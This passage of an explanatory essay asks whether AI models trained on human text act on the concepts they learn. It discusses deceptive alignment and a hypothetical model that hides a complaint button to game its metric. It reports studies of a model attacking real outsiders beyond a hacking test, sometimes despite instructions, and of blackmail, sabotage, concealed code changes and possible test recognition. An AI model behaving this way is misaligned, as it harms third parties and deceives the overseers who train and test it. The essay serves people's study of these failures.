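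His last argument is about what happens when a system examines its own goals. A system that is kind only to people it can see might notice the inconsistency and extend its kindness to everyone, as many people would hope to do. It might also decide that the kindness was the mistake and drop it.

One reply is that much of this concerns evolution, whereas alignment by default relies on a single system learning from data. Another reader agreed that kindness won't appear unless someone aims for it, but thought training could still produce it. *What are the best arguments for against AIs being slightly "nice"*, which asks for better arguments on both sides, reports Christiano's argument that AI systems will plausibly be at least somewhat nice, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. But a comment on *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* attributes human niceness to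 an evolutionary history in which individuals met repeatedly and neighbours tended to behave alike, and notes that a powerful AI system would have no such history with us.

Soares's first three arguments make it unlikely that an AI system would become kind by itself, but they don't show that a model trained on human writing would lack the concept of kindness. A concept can be an accident of history and still be easy to learn from text, as the astrological idea of a typical Scorpio is. A model can learn what people mean by "kind" from the way they write about one another. The argument about reflection is harder to answer, because it applies even to a system that has the right concept and acts on it.

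### Shared concepts and opposite goals

Two chess players may see the board in the same terms, such as material advantage and king safety, while each tries to beat the other. Sharing these concepts doesn't bring their goals any closer. If anything, it helps each player anticipate and frustrate the other's plans.

A model can likewise understand what its developers intended without having any reason to do it. Suppose the company's system has learned to minimize complaints and can now act on the website as well as label messages. It understands that the company wanted less abuse, but it judges plans by how many complaints they lead to. It therefore chooses to hide the complaint button instead of removing the abusive messages, because hiding the button leads to fewer complaints. It uses its knowledge of the company's intentions only to predict that the company will object.

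The outcome depends on which goal training produces in the first place. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that if developers reward a natural target, the model is less likely to end up pursuing a rough approximation of it. This is because the model will probably already have an accurate concept of the target.

A commenter replied that this doesn't help with *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so lets it pursue a different goal later. Such a model has an accurate concept of the target, but uses it to predict what its trainers will reward. The commenter thought that a natural target might even make deception more likely. If the model first learns the concept as part of its understanding of the world, something still has to connect the concept to its behaviour. One of the simplest ways this could happen is that a model with some other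 goal works out that it should act as its trainers want.

David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts the chance of deceptive alignment below 1%, while the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that it is the default outcome. Much depends on whether a model understands the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own. If it does, training can turn that understanding directly into a goal. If it already has another long-term goal and knows that it is in training, it has a reason to pretend to share the intended one. Pretraining on human text favours the first case, because the model learns what people want long before anyone trains it to carry out long tasks.

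Almost any long-term goal would give a model the same reason to behave well in training, so there are far more ways to be deceptive than to have the intended goal. This seems to make deception more likely, but training doesn't produce goals at random. Fine-tuning experiments suggest that it tends to produce rules built from features the model can already use easily, and the intended goal might be one of these.

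Evolution is the usual example of a process that selected for one thing and produced minds that wanted others. It favoured humans who passed on more copies of their genes, but *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly give up some of this genetic success for other things they value. The parallel with AI is imperfect because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive, whereas a pretrained model has a fairly good concept of what its developers want before fine-tuning begins.

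### A gap between answers and actions

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about whether models act on what they know. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

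The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so it might simply have been mistaken. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in simulated replays. They took the progress summary the model was working from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue its task and, separately, asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

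After about four of the additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet even with all 16, it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

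Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who used such assistants would have that file too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable models from Anthropic made fewer such arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks.

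The gap between answers and actions is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model will act on any concept it has. Mythos 5 accurately applied the concept of harming a real person when the question was about harm. But the gap may partly arise because a question about harm prompts the model to consider the concept, whereas a long technical task may not. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the replays that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

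The replays were also simulated, so a model that suspected this was right, and it may have behaved differently than it would towards a real person. But the original attack did target a real person, and Mythos 5 largely obeyed the explicit instruction in the replays, so it wasn't ignoring the summary.

Across 100 other simulated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider 60% of the time. Five of the other seven models also did so, at rates from 0.3% to 32%. Anthropic's newer models rarely or never did, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the researchers were testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test.

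### Training on reasons

There is also evidence that training can change a model's behavior well beyond its examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on an earlier problem at Anthropic, where models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They thought the main cause was that nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so it hadn't taught the models how to behave when acting on their own. The same gap in training might help explain why Mythos 5 answered questions about harm better than it acted.

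Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

A different kind of training data worked about as well with far less text. In these conversations, a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model never had to act, but its own misconduct still fell sharply. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. Before training, Claude Sonnet 4 itself rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing the character and values the company wants its models to have. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

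Like the labels discussed earlier, examples of good behaviour can fit more than one rule. Ten thousand refusals to commit sabotage are consistent with "act with integrity", but also with "refuse in stories like this one". Explaining why sabotage is wrong favours the broader rule, much as a labeller would convey more by writing "this is abusive because it demeans the recipient" than by ticking a box. The explanation can only work if the model already understands the reasons, and shared concepts would help with that.

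Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on documents about different principles. The same examples can therefore teach different goals, depending on how the model interprets them.

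Models that knew the principles still didn't always adopt them. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, even though they were supposed to be Claude. They also behaved worse in the fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training seems to have attached the values partly to a character that the models don't always adopt.

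The effect may also depend heavily on the method. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about badly behaved AI systems made a model behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

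By May 2026, Anthropic had used its methods on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5, and it presumably used them on Mythos 5 too. If so, they didn't prevent the behaviour AISI observed two months later. Despite the progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic has also found new problems in other simulated settings, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code. Training on principles evidently can turn some of a model's knowledge of good conduct into behaviour, but not reliably enough to predict its actions from its knowledge.
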